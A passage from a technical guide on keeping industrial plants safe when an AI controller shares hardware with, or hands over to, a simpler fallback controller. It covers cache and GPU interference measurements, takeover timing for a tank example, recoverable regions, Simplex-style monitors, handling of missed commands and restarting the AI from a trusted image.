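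Later studies found large slowdowns on newer hardware. Caches and main memory are divided into banks, which can work in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) measured slowdowns of up to 8.7 times when programs used the same cache bank, and none when they used different banks. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in main memory. *SP-IMPact* (Costa, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tested programs in separate virtual machines. Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues built a research chip for running AI beside critical tasks and measured it with its protections off and on (*A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications*, 2025).

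| Study | Platform | Program affected | Competing work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechtel and Yun | Raspberry Pi 3 | Reads from the shared cache | Three cores writing to memory | 346× |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Reads a large array from memory | Three cores writing to one memory bank | 88× |
| Costa and colleagues | Four-core Arm board | Automotive benchmark | Three cores writing to a 1-megabyte buffer | 2.25× |
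| Garofalo and colleagues | Research chip, protections off | Critical task using external memory | Bulk data transfer | 225× |

None of the figures is a proven maximum. In the first three tests, the researchers wrote the competing programs to cause interference. An ordinary AI model would probably interfere less, though a large network also moves a lot of data through memory.

### Remedies, from a separate core to a separate chip

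The table lists the main remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What it protects | What the AI and the safeguard still share |
|---|---|---|
| A core for each | Processor time | Cache, memory, buses, power, cooling |
| Cache partitioning | Space in the cache | The cache's internal buffers, memory, buses, power, cooling |
| Memory-bandwidth limits | A minimum speed of memory access | Cache, memory and buses at a limited rate, power, cooling |
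| Hypervisor with fixed partitions | Memory contents, cores and devices | Cache, memory bandwidth and buses unless it also limits them, interrupt controllers, power, cooling |
| Separate chip with its own memory, clock and power supply | Everything on the chip | Sensors, actuators, network links, the cabinet |

Assigning each program its own core was not enough in any of the tests above, because the slowdowns occurred without competition for the core.

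Cache partitioning usually relies on *cache colouring*, in which the operating system chooses memory addresses so that each program's data fall in a different part of the cache. This prevents the AI controller from pushing out the fallback's data. On the Raspberry Pi 3, partitioning cut the share of cache reads that missed from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program ran about as slowly as before because the partitions still shared buffers. Bechtel and Yun (2020), in *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, later raised execution times up to 111-fold with attacks that work even on partitioned caches. Partitioning also leaves each program with less cache. In Costa's test, one benchmark limited to two of the cache's eight parts took 1.45 times as long, even with nothing else running.

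MemGuard, a Linux module, limits memory traffic directly. It counts each core's memory accesses and pauses a core that has used its budget until the next interval, for example the next millisecond. Bechtel and Yun added a separate limit for writes, which had caused most of the harm. A write limit of 50 megabytes a second reduced the slowdown on the Pi 3 from 345 times to 1.2 times, while the limited cores could still read at 500 megabytes a second.

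The difficulty lies in choosing a limit that is safe in the worst case. Requests for different rows of the same memory bank have to wait for one another, so if all traffic goes to one bank, the bandwidth falls to

guaranteed bandwidth = 64 bytes ÷ row cycle time

With a typical row cycle of 60 nanoseconds, this is about 1.07 gigabytes a second. On a Jetson Orin AGX, an NVIDIA computer for robots and machines, Sullivan and colleagues measured 1.04 gigabytes a second, which is 0.5% of the 204.8 peak. The 88-fold slowdown on the Pi 5 came from even less traffic, under 440 megabytes a second, so a total limit at that level would not have prevented it. A limit that ignores banks therefore has to be very low, which leaves most of the memory's bandwidth unused.

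Sullivan's team designed a circuit that limits traffic to each memory bank separately. In a simulated four-core processor, it kept the slowdown between 1.10 and 1.13 times. Ordinary programs ran on average 5.74 times faster than under a single limit for the whole memory. Because the circuit requires new hardware, it cannot protect a fallback on an existing board.

A *hypervisor* is a layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A hypervisor with fixed partitions assigns cores, memory and devices to each virtual machine at start-up and does not reassign them, so a crashed or corrupted AI system cannot overwrite the fallback controller's memory or take its core. For this reason, the pendulum and rover experiments described later used a hypervisor to run both controllers on one computer.

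Partitioning alone does not protect timing. In Costa and colleagues' test under the Bao hypervisor, a benchmark's run time rose from 4.37 to 9.83 milliseconds when another virtual machine wrote heavily to memory. Giving the benchmark half of the cache reduced the slowdown only from 2.25 to 1.80 times. A hypervisor that hosts a fallback therefore also needs memory-bandwidth limits.

A single chip can provide much better isolation if its designers plan for it. The chip that Garofalo and colleagues built can break up long data transfers and give each source a traffic budget. These measures cut the delay from 225-fold to about 5-fold. Reserving more than half of the cache for the critical task then restored 75% of its undisturbed performance. In a second test, two accelerators with separate paths to memory each ran as fast together as alone. The chip also has a safety area with private memory,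 where three cores execute the same instructions and compare results. However, this area is on the same piece of silicon as the AI hardware, so overheating could affect both.

A separate chip with its own memory, clock and power supply removes all of these paths, but the two computers still need a link. A faulty AI computer could flood the link with messages, and a fallback that processed each one on arrival would fall behind. The freshness check described earlier avoids this because it reads only the newest message in each cycle.

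### Sharing a graphics processor

A GPU consists of units called *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), which perform many calculations in parallel. By default, programs take turns using the whole GPU. NVIDIA offers three mechanisms for running them side by side:

- *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) lets several programs run at once. According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), they still share memory capacity, memory bandwidth and cache, and a fatal GPU fault in one program also causes errors in the others running at that moment.
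- *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides the hardware into partitions, each with its own SMs and memory. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that the connection to the main processor remains shared and that the partition sizes are inflexible.
- *Green Contexts* restrict a program to a fixed set of SMs but do not isolate memory. On a recent type of data-centre GPU with two computing dies, NVIDIA's software adds a separate control over which die holds a program's data, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, describe.

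*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares MPS and MIG on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and MPS and Green Contexts on two small Jetson Orin computers.

The researchers first looked for the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition models could run reliably without competition. A test program ran the model 1,000 times, averaged the five slowest times and used the inverse of that average as the starting rate. It then raised the rate until a run failed to finish before the next was due, which counted as a *timeout*. A rate passed only if three further batches of 1,000 runs had no timeouts. If any batch had one, the program tried a lower rate. The table gives the results for three models in runs per second.

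| Model | A100, whole GPU | A100, MIG partition | Orin Nano, whole GPU | Orin Nano, Green Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (small) | 147 | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ViT B 16 (medium) | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |

The MIG partition had three of the A100's seven slices, and the Green Context had half of the Orin Nano's SMs. It is odd that ConvNeXt Large's rate did not change on the A100, because in a separate test the model's throughput grew in proportion to the number of slices.

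In the competing-load test, one program ran a model at its highest reliable rate. A second program ran the same model, starting at one run per second and speeding up to its own maximum. With perfect isolation, the first program would have no timeouts.

On the A100, the medium model had the most timeouts when the programs took turns, and far fewer with MPS. With MIG, its timeouts stayed close to zero at every rate. The large model had some timeouts under MIG when the second program ran fast, so even hardware partitions did not isolate it completely. The small model had very few under any mechanism. A few timeouts may also be due to the method, since 3,000 clean runs are still compatible with a timeout rate of 0.1%.

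Green Contexts isolated the programs poorly on the Orin Nano. When both halves of the GPU were busy, the board approached its 20-watt power limit and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half speed. Both programs slowed down, even though each had its own SMs. Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Orin AGX, with the same number of SMs per program and the clock fixed at the Nano's top speed. Timeouts fell sharply, and isolation came close to that of MIG. Shared power is the likely cause, although the AGX's greater memory bandwidth may also have helped.

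NVIDIA has since brought MIG to a small computer, the Jetson Thor. The company's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency* announces two partitions with dedicated computing units, cache and memory bandwidth. However, NVIDIA's documentation, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, lists 0.00 gigabytes of memory for every partition. *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user's report on the company's forum, explains that both partitions share the computer's single memory. Engineers should test a critical program on the Jetson Thor under heavy memory traffic, including traffic from the ordinary processor cores, before relying on the partition.

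Isolation also depends on the length of calculations that the hardware cannot interrupt. *MESC* (2024) found that such calculations on AI accelerators can delay urgent tasks by tens of thousands to several hundred million clock cycles. At one gigahertz, 300 million cycles take 0.3 seconds.

*ScaleRAN* (Hamard, Leguay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets AI programs use the part of a mobile base station's GPU that is not needed for decoding incoming data. The station has to decode the data within 0.5 milliseconds, so the system predicts the decoding time and chooses among 11 ways of dividing the SMs with Green Contexts. The best policy met 99.96% of deadlines, which still means almost one miss a second at 2,000 deadlines a second. Some AI models caused many more misses because their calculations filled their share of the GPU and ran for longer than 0.5 milliseconds, and a new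 division takes effect only when the current calculation ends. A radio network can resend lost data, but a plant's safety monitor should not depend on a GPU shared in this way.

### Stable outputs, late answers

Testing a model's outputs does not reveal interference. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the same image-recognition network on the GPU and on the CPU cores of a Jetson Orin Nano Super. Each run had to finish within 100 milliseconds. Other programs loaded the cores, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and kept four Bluetooth connections open.

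The outputs remained stable on both paths. Across 107,500 runs, no class probability moved by more than 0.025 from its value without load, half the limit Swami had set. The timing differed greatly:

| Path and load | Mean time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, no load | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| GPU, combined load | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Processor cores, no load | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor cores, 25% load | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
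| Processor cores, combined load | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, the mean response time on the processor cores was only a third of the time budget, yet at least 1% of runs were late. The device would have passed an accuracy test in every condition. Swami proposes that device makers test output stability and the 99th percentile of response time together, under load. A plant controller would need a stricter timing criterion than a percentile.

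The experiment is weaker evidence for the benefit of separate hardware. The two paths used different software and number formats, and the GPU times included preparing the image while the other times did not. The network on the processor cores also had no reservation, so much of its delay probably came from waiting for processor time. A reservation would have limited that wait.

In Swami's test, running up to four other models on the GPU did not disturb the network, whereas Martín and colleagues found poor isolation on a closely related board. Spare capacity probably explains the difference. Swami's network used about a tenth of its time budget, while Martín's models ran as fast as they reliably could. Running a critical model well below its maximum rate is a simple way to protect it, but leaves the GPU underused.

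### When a separate device is the simpler argument

A second computer adds cost, wiring, space and another device to maintain. Sharing one computer has less visible drawbacks. Engineers have to leave capacity unused, measure how much each safeguard slows under the worst load they can construct, and repeat the measurements when the AI model or the hardware changes. The contrast between the Raspberry Pi 2 and 3 shows that a result on one board is a poor guide to the next. Aviation has its own guidance on multicore interference, described later. The safety argument for a separate device is much shorter, because the AI controller cannot slow the fallback's processor or memory if it does not use them.

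Separation is therefore usually the better choice when the fallback is simple. A program that holds a tank's level or closes a valve fits on a PLC or a small microcontroller, and many plants already have a PLC. If the AI controller runs on a server and sends its commands to that PLC, the fallback is separate from the AI without extra hardware. Moving both functions onto one computer to save money would remove that separation.

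Sharing can be reasonable where space or power is very limited, or where the fallback needs a large processor. It is also easier to justify when the plant reacts slowly. Even a 346-fold slowdown would delay a 2-millisecond fallback by less than a second, which matters little for a tank that takes 30 seconds to overflow but would be unacceptable in grid protection.

Engineers can also isolate only the most basic safeguard, an external watchdog with its own clock and power supply. The fallback then shares a board with the AI controller, and the watchdog forces the outputs into a safe state if the fallback is late. NVIDIA sells industrial AI computers with an on-board safety module, which could suit such a design. Buyers should check whether the module has its own clock, memory and power supply, because a module on the same board may share them with the AI controller.

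## When the fallback controller must take over

A fallback controller with its own processor can still fail if it takes over too late, when the tank is already too full or the reactor too hot for it to prevent an accident. The *recoverable region* is the set of plant states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. The fallback therefore has to be in control before the plant leaves this region.

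### The timing condition

Suppose an AI controller fails at the worst moment, just after sending a command that drives the plant toward danger at full speed. The plant keeps following that command while the watchdog waits for its timeout, the monitor reaches a decision and the switch passes control to the fallback. The takeover is in time if

detection + decision + switching ≤ time until the plant leaves the recoverable region

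The fallback also needs time to act, for example to close a valve. The recoverable region already allows for this, because a state belongs to it only if the fallback can finish its action before the hazardous event. Engineers who have not calculated the region can use a more cautious version:

detection + decision + switching + fallback action ≤ process safety time

The condition also limits where the AI controller may operate. If the plant can approach the edge of the region at speed v, and detection, decision and switching take a total time T, the AI controller has to give up control at a distance of at least v × T from the edge.

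### How full a tank may get

The tank from the first section takes in up to 0.1 cubic metres a second. If its floor area is 5 square metres, the level rises by at most 0.02 metres a second. The tank overflows at 3.00 metres. The monitor receives level readings only in the AI controller's messages, so it has no new readings when the messages stop. The watchdog times out after 5 seconds, deciding and switching take 1 second, and the fallback then closes the inlet valve at a steady rate over 6 seconds.

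While the valve closes, the inflow falls steadily from its maximum to zero, so its average is half the maximum:

rise while closing = 6 s × 0.01 m/s = 0.06 m

The tank is therefore recoverable up to 2.94 m. Before closing begins, the level can rise by

(5 s + 1 s) × 0.02 m/s = 0.12 m

The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback controller by the time the tank level reaches 2.82 m, even if the AI controller is working normally. If the AI controller stopped responding just above that level, the tank could overflow.

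The times in the cautious version of the condition total 12 seconds, which means a rise of 0.24 m at full inflow and a limit of 2.76 m. This limit is lower because the cautious version ignores the fall in inflow as the valve closes. The table shows how other changes affect the limit.

| Arrangement | Rise before closing begins | Highest level under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second timeout | 0.12 m | 2.82 m |
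| 10-second timeout | 0.22 m | 2.72 m |
| Separate level sensor, read every second | 0.04 m | 2.90 m |
| Operator who starts closing the valve 60 seconds after the alarm | 1.30 m | 1.64 m |

Doubling the timeout reduces the usable depth of the tank by 10 centimetres. A separate sensor adds 8 centimetres, because the monitor can then detect a rising level without waiting for the watchdog. With an operator as the only fallback, the AI controller could use little more than half the tank.

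### Finding the recoverable region

The 2.82-metre limit is a *hand-set envelope*, a fixed limit that engineers derive from a worst-case calculation or from experience. Such limits are easy to inspect, and any PLC can check them. But they are safe only while their assumptions hold. If the plant later adds a pump that raises the worst inflow to 0.03 metres a second, the correct limit falls to 2.73 metres, and the old one would let the tank overflow.

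Separate limits also work poorly when danger depends on a combination of values. A level well above its target may be harmless if it is steady and dangerous if it is rising fast. A *Lyapunov ellipsoid* takes such combinations into account. Let x be the list of the plant's deviations from its target state. The region is then the set of states for which

xᵀPx ≤ 1

where P is a table of weights, so that xᵀPx is a single number that grows with the deviations. It behaves like stored energy. If the plant under the fallback's control follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax, engineers choose a positive definite matrix Q, which makes xᵀQx positive for any deviation, and solve

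AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. The rate of change of xᵀPx is then −xᵀQx, which is always negative away from the target. Under the fallback, the number can only fall, so a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid never leaves it. Engineers scale P so that the ellipsoid is as large as possible without crossing a safety limit or requiring more than the actuators can deliver.

Suppose, for illustration, that the region for a tank is

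(level deviation ÷ 0.5 m)² + (rate of rise ÷ 0.02 m/s)² ≤ 1

A level 0.30 m too high and rising at 0.01 m/s scores 0.61, which is inside the boundary. A level 0.45 m too high and rising at 0.015 m/s scores 1.37, which is outside it, although neither the level nor the rate exceeds its own limit. The check takes a few multiplications, so its running time is easy to bound.

Ellipsoids are conservative because they are symmetric. A level 0.45 m too low and falling at 0.015 m/s also scores 1.37, though it poses no risk of overflow. The method is also harder to apply when the plant's equations are nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct a trusted fallback and monitor for such plants.

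*Reachability analysis* can find regions of recoverable states that have irregular shapes. It starts from a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach under the fallback, given limits on disturbances. If the plant stays safe throughout and ends in a region already known to be stable, all the starting states are recoverable. The calculation has to enclose each curved set in a simpler shape, and the excess accumulates from step to step, so the analysis may reject states that are recoverable.

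Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combined the two methods for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They first calculated an ellipsoid in which the fallback is stable. They then divided the remaining states into small cells and kept those from which reachability analysis showed a safe return to the ellipsoid. These calculations took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback, but the robot only has to look up the stored result.

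### Checking the predicted state

A monitor must check whether the plant's next state is recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues point out that if it checks only whether the next state is safe, it will switch too late in any plant with inertia. For example, when the tank level is at 2.95 m and will reach 2.97 m one second later, the tank does not overflow at either level, but the valve can no longer close in time to prevent an overflow.

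The monitor has to predict whether the plant will still be recoverable when the fallback could first act, not only check that it is recoverable now. At 2.93 m, the fallback could still prevent an overflow if it acted at once, but not after another 6 seconds of full inflow. The 2.82 m limit includes this prediction, based on the worst inflow.

A monitor that also checks the AI controller's command can be less strict. Suppose the level is 2.85 m and the command keeps the valve a quarter open, so the level rises by at most 0.005 m/s. After 6 seconds it would be at most 2.88 m, still within the recoverable region, so the monitor can accept the command. The monitor should still check the present state. A reading outside the region means an earlier prediction was wrong, so the monitor should switch to the fallback controller without relying on a new prediction.

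Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, prove how far ahead a monitor has to look. If it takes a reading every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to act, the monitor must look ahead by

2ε + h

and finish each check within ε. One ε covers the time until the result is ready, and the other covers the time until the next result replaces it. For the tank with a separate sensor, ε is 1 second and h is 6, so the monitor must look 8 seconds ahead. At full inflow the level rises 0.16 m in that time, which gives a limit of 2.84 m. The exact limit of 2.90 m is higher because it allows for the falling inflow while the valve closes.

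A prediction also depends on how well the model matches the plant. Jäger and colleagues injected faults that steered the robot off its path, and varied how far ahead the monitor looked. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within its 1-metre limit in all 4,000 runs, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the monitor had to look much further ahead.

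| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The longer prediction acts as a safety margin for these effects, but the researchers found its length by trial, so the original proof does not cover it. With 15 steps, the fallback took over 70 times and the robot never crossed the limit. By the 3/n rule from the section on execution bounds, this result is still compatible with a failure in about 4% of takeovers.

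The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average, in a control period of 50 milliseconds. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average, and the researchers call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap.

### What the actuator does in the meantime

The actuator still needs a command between the first missing command and the takeover. The usual choices are to hold the last command or to set the command to zero. For a valve, engineers have to specify whether zero means closed or the normal operating position. An AI controller can also send several future commands with each answer, which the PLC stores and follows if the next answer does not arrive. This suits predictive controllers, which already calculate such a sequence.

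Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, show how to calculate the number of missed commands in a row that a linear control loop can tolerate. In a cycle with a new command, the state of the loop changes from x to A_H x, where A_H is a matrix that describes the plant and its controller. In a cycle without one, it changes to A_M x. A series of i misses followed by an on-time command therefore multiplies the state by

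A_H × A_Mⁱ

If the loop may miss up to n commands in a row, i can be any number from 0 to n, and the series can follow one another in any order. The *joint spectral radius* is the fastest long-run growth that any order can produce. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out and the loop is stable. The exact value is hard to calculate, so the method gives lower and upper bounds.

One example is an unstable plant with a control period of 10 milliseconds. Without control, a deviation can grow by about 10.5% per period. The following bounds applied when the computer held the last command and aborted late runs.

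| Longest run of misses | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.935 | Stable |
| 6 | 0.891 | 1.005 | Uncertain |
| 7 | 0.961 | 1.083 | Uncertain |
| 8 | 1.066 | 1.172 | Unstable for some sequences |

The plant thus tolerates 5 misses in a row, or 50 milliseconds without a new command, which limits how long the watchdog can wait before tripping. In the earlier example with bursts of delays, the watchdog had to wait for 20 misses to keep false trips rare, which would be far too long for this plant.

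The researchers repeated the analysis for an electric steering motor with a period of 10 microseconds and for other ways of handling a late run. The table gives the number of consecutive misses for which they could prove stability.

| Command after a miss | Late run | Unstable plant | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Abort | 5 | 2 |
| Hold | Finish, skip the next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Finish, queue the next | 0 | 0 |
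| Zero | Abort | 1 | Any number |
| Zero | Finish, skip the next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero | Finish, queue the next | 1 | 1 |

Holding the last command works better for the unstable plant, while setting the command to zero works better for the motor. The motor's currents settle without control, but an outdated command can keep pushing them the wrong way. Finishing a late run is often worse than aborting it because the result relies on old measurements. However, an aborted run has to start again from the beginning, which makes it harder to guarantee that the next one will be on time.

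### Stable but still dangerous

Stability means only that the plant eventually returns to its target. A controller can be stable even if the tank it controls overflows before settling at the right level. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) therefore proposes measuring how far missed deadlines can push a system from the path it would have followed without them. Engineers can compare that distance with a safety limit, such as the top of the tank.

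Vreman (2023), in *Analysis of Embedded Controllers Subject to Computational Overruns*, measured the temporary effect of missed commands on a real inverted pendulum, which falls over without control. The controller ran every 10 milliseconds and missed 20 commands in a row. Vreman repeated the experiment 500 times for each way of handling the missed commands, using a performance measure that combines squared deviations with control effort. When the computer held the last command, this measure peaked at 34 to 44 times its normal value. When the command was set to zero, the peak was only about 4 times normal.

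Simulations of 133 stable plants typical of the process industry gave the opposite result. After 10 missed commands, the plants recovered faster if the computer had held the last command than if it had set the command to zero. Vreman attributes this to the slowly changing disturbances in the simulations. The last command was already compensating for the disturbance, and setting it to zero removed that compensation.

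Maggio's unstable plant tolerated more missed deadlines when the actuator held its last command, while Vreman's unstable pendulum stayed closer to its target when the command was set to zero. Engineers therefore cannot choose between the two based only on whether the plant is stable without control. For slow loops such as temperature, holding the last command for a few cycles is a reasonable starting point, but engineers should confirm it with a model of the plant and set a maximum number of cycles.

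### Choosing the fallback action

Once the fallback takes over, it needs a way to keep the plant safe for longer than a few cycles.

| Fallback | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The plant is safe when stopped | Loses the service, which may itself be dangerous |
| Hold the last command | The gap is short and conditions are steady | The command may become unsafe |
| Classical control, such as PID | Sensors and actuators still work | Often less efficient, and may recover from fewer states |
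| Fixed schedule | Demand is predictable | Cannot respond to unusual events |
| Manual control | Operators have minutes to respond | Slow, and operators may not know the current state |

Shutdown is the simplest choice and often the easiest to certify, but not every plant is safe when it stops. After a shutdown, a reactor that produces its own heat still needs cooling, and a hospital still needs electricity. In the tank example, closing the inlet valve prevents an overflow but eventually leaves the tank empty. If the tank supplies cooling water, a better fallback is a simple level controller that fully closes the valve only when the water is near the top.

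*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes fallbacks that would keep three city services running in a simpler form. Power grids would return to a dispatch plan that can survive the loss of any single component. If supply ran short, they would rotate power cuts but exempt clinics and lifts. Buildings would keep temperature and air quality within fixed limits. Traffic signals would follow a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

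In the traffic simulation, this kind of fallback cut the median wait for pedestrians from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6 seconds to the average vehicle delay, so a fallback can leave some people better off. The simulations used invented data, and unfair or harmful decisions, not late ones, triggered the fallbacks. The results therefore do not show how well the fallbacks would handle a sudden timing failure.

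Engineers can also combine several forms of fallback. A plant might hold the last command for three cycles, switch to classical control, and shut down only if a variable keeps moving toward its limit. Each step takes time, so the timing condition has to hold for the whole sequence. In the tank example, manual control is too slow to be the first step, but an operator can take over once the level controller has stabilised the tank.

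### When the fallback takes over too often

The main objection to the Simplex architecture is that it can be too conservative. If the calculated region is much smaller than the true one, the monitor takes control away from the AI controller when there is no danger. These needless takeovers cause the same problems as false watchdog trips. How long each takeover lasts depends on the rules for returning to AI control, which the next section covers.

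Some designs avoid an abrupt switch. A *safety filter* changes the AI controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe, and a *blending* controller gradually mixes in the fallback's command. Jäger and colleagues note that a filter may have to solve an optimisation problem every cycle, which can be hard to do within a fixed time. Blended commands can cancel each other out, and the mixture is difficult to prove safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant in which the trusted controller sends limited information to the untrusted one to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

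**Black-box Simplex** replaces the precalculated region with a check of a specific plan. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes between designs that rely on a heavily verified fallback and designs that assume nothing about it, and notes that both can offer formal guarantees. The design by Mehmood and colleagues is of the latter kind. In every cycle:

1. The AI controller proposes a command.
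2. The fallback adds further commands that should bring the plant to a safe state.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the plant stays safe throughout and remains safe when the last command continues indefinitely.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it and sends the first command. Otherwise, it sends the next command from the plan already stored.

The safety proof shows that the system always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. This holds even if both controllers are wrong, or if a controller's answer or the monitor's check is late, because the system then continues with the stored plan. A second theorem shows that the AI controller always stays in charge if its commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every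 safe plan.

For the tank, a plan could be to leave the valve fully open for one more second and then close it. The level would rise by 0.02 m and then by 0.06 m, so the monitor could accept the plan up to 2.92 m if the check took almost no time. This limit is 10 cm higher than with the 5-second watchdog, because the valve starts to close as soon as a new plan fails to arrive. But any message more than a second late also makes the valve start closing. A plan that waits 5 seconds before closing would avoid most of these interruptions but lower the limit to 2.84 m.

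Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward one another, with neural networks as the fallback. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and changed their routes less.

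This design requires more computing while the plant is running. For seven simulated robots with simple equations, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead in the 2 seconds between decisions, which is probably too short for such a manoeuvre. A check that runs out of time takes control away from the AI controller, which is the problem the design is meant to solve, though it does not make the system unsafe. The proof also assumes that the model covers everything the plant can do. The delivery robot's deviation of more than 11 metres shows how wrong a prediction can be when the model is incomplete.

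**Several fallback controllers** can together recover from more states than a single fallback can. The monitor accepts a command if at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a slow fallback and a fast one. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.41 m from its path when the slow fallback took over and 0.39 m when the fast one did. With both available, the average was 0.44 m, so the untrusted controller had slightly more room. On the real robot, with predictions 10 steps ahead, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 m of its path, but the pair did not. The robot crossed the limit when the monitor switched directly to the fast fallback.

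Fallbacks can also differ in how much computing they need. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a set of fallbacks that run at different rates, with a policy for switching between them that respects a limit on computing resources.

**Regions for present conditions** leave out dangers that cannot currently occur. If the tank's operators know that only one of two pumps can run for the next ten minutes, the worst inflow may be 0.01 metres a second instead of 0.02. The limit with a 5-second timeout then rises from 2.82 to 2.91 metres. This higher limit is safe only if the information remains correct until the fallback has finished its recovery, so it is unsafe if the second pump can start automatically.

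Jäger and colleagues calculated separate regions of recoverable states for different bends in the robot's path. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates a range for how sharply the path ahead may bend and accepts only states recoverable for every bend in that range. Averaging the estimate over many points on the path filters out noise but can miss a sharp bend, while using only a few points causes needless takeovers.

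In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot along a real urban route. The monitor looked 12 steps ahead and used both fallbacks. Over three runs, leaving out the start and end of the route, the fallback took over once per run on average, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. So few takeovers suggest the monitor was not overly strict. But the researchers did not repeat the drive with a single fixed region, so the number of takeovers the method avoided is unknown.

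## Restart, return to AI control and failures of the fallback

When a fallback controller takes over, its first command may differ sharply from the AI controller's last one. A valve that jumps from 40% to 90% open can cause a pressure surge even if either position is safe on its own. Engineers call a switch that avoids such jumps *bumpless transfer*. According to *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019), the same problem arises when an operator switches from manual to automatic control.

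### Taking over without a jump

The jump usually comes from the fallback's memory. Many industrial controllers calculate

command = gain × error + accumulated correction

The accumulated correction keeps growing while an error persists. As long as the AI controller runs the plant, the fallback's own commands have no effect, so its correction can drift to an extreme value. To prevent this, the fallback can recalculate the correction in every cycle from the real valve position:

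accumulated correction = actual position − gain × error

Suppose the valve is 40% open, the level is 0.1 m below its target and the gain is 50 percentage points per metre. The level error contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5 points, so the correction is 40 − 5 = 35 points. The fallback's first command would then be 5 + 35 = 40%, the same as the valve's current position.

*H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (Grapentin, Hans and Raisch, 2025) extends this idea to controllers with several internal variables. One of its two controllers maximises a turbine's power, and the other follows a power target. At each switch, the computer sets the incoming controller's internal state so that its calculated past commands and measurements match the real ones as closely as possible. In a simulation with fluctuating wind, the controllers alternated several times within 10 seconds without large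 jumps in blade angle or generator torque. The method uses only the plant's actual inputs and outputs, so it should also work when the outgoing controller is a neural network whose internal state nobody can interpret.

Engineers need to let emergency actions bypass the step that matches the fallback's output to the AI controller's last command, because that command may be causing the danger. For example, if the controller has left the inlet valve fully open and the tank is nearly full, the fallback should close the valve at once.

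The fallback also needs current measurements from its own connection to the sensors. In the tank example, a level reading that is 30 seconds old can be wrong by 0.6 m. Some values, such as the rate of rise, take at least two readings to calculate, and filters need time to settle. The fallback should therefore run continuously in its reserved processor time, with its output disconnected, instead of starting only when the AI controller fails.

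### Restarting the AI controller

While the fallback runs the plant, the AI computer can restart from a *trusted image*, a stored copy of the software and model that the running programs cannot change. A restart clears hung tasks, corrupted memory and any malicious program that entered after start-up. It does not remove a fault in the image itself, which is why Mars Pathfinder's resets recurred. The computer should save its logs before restarting, because the restart erases evidence of the cause of the failure.

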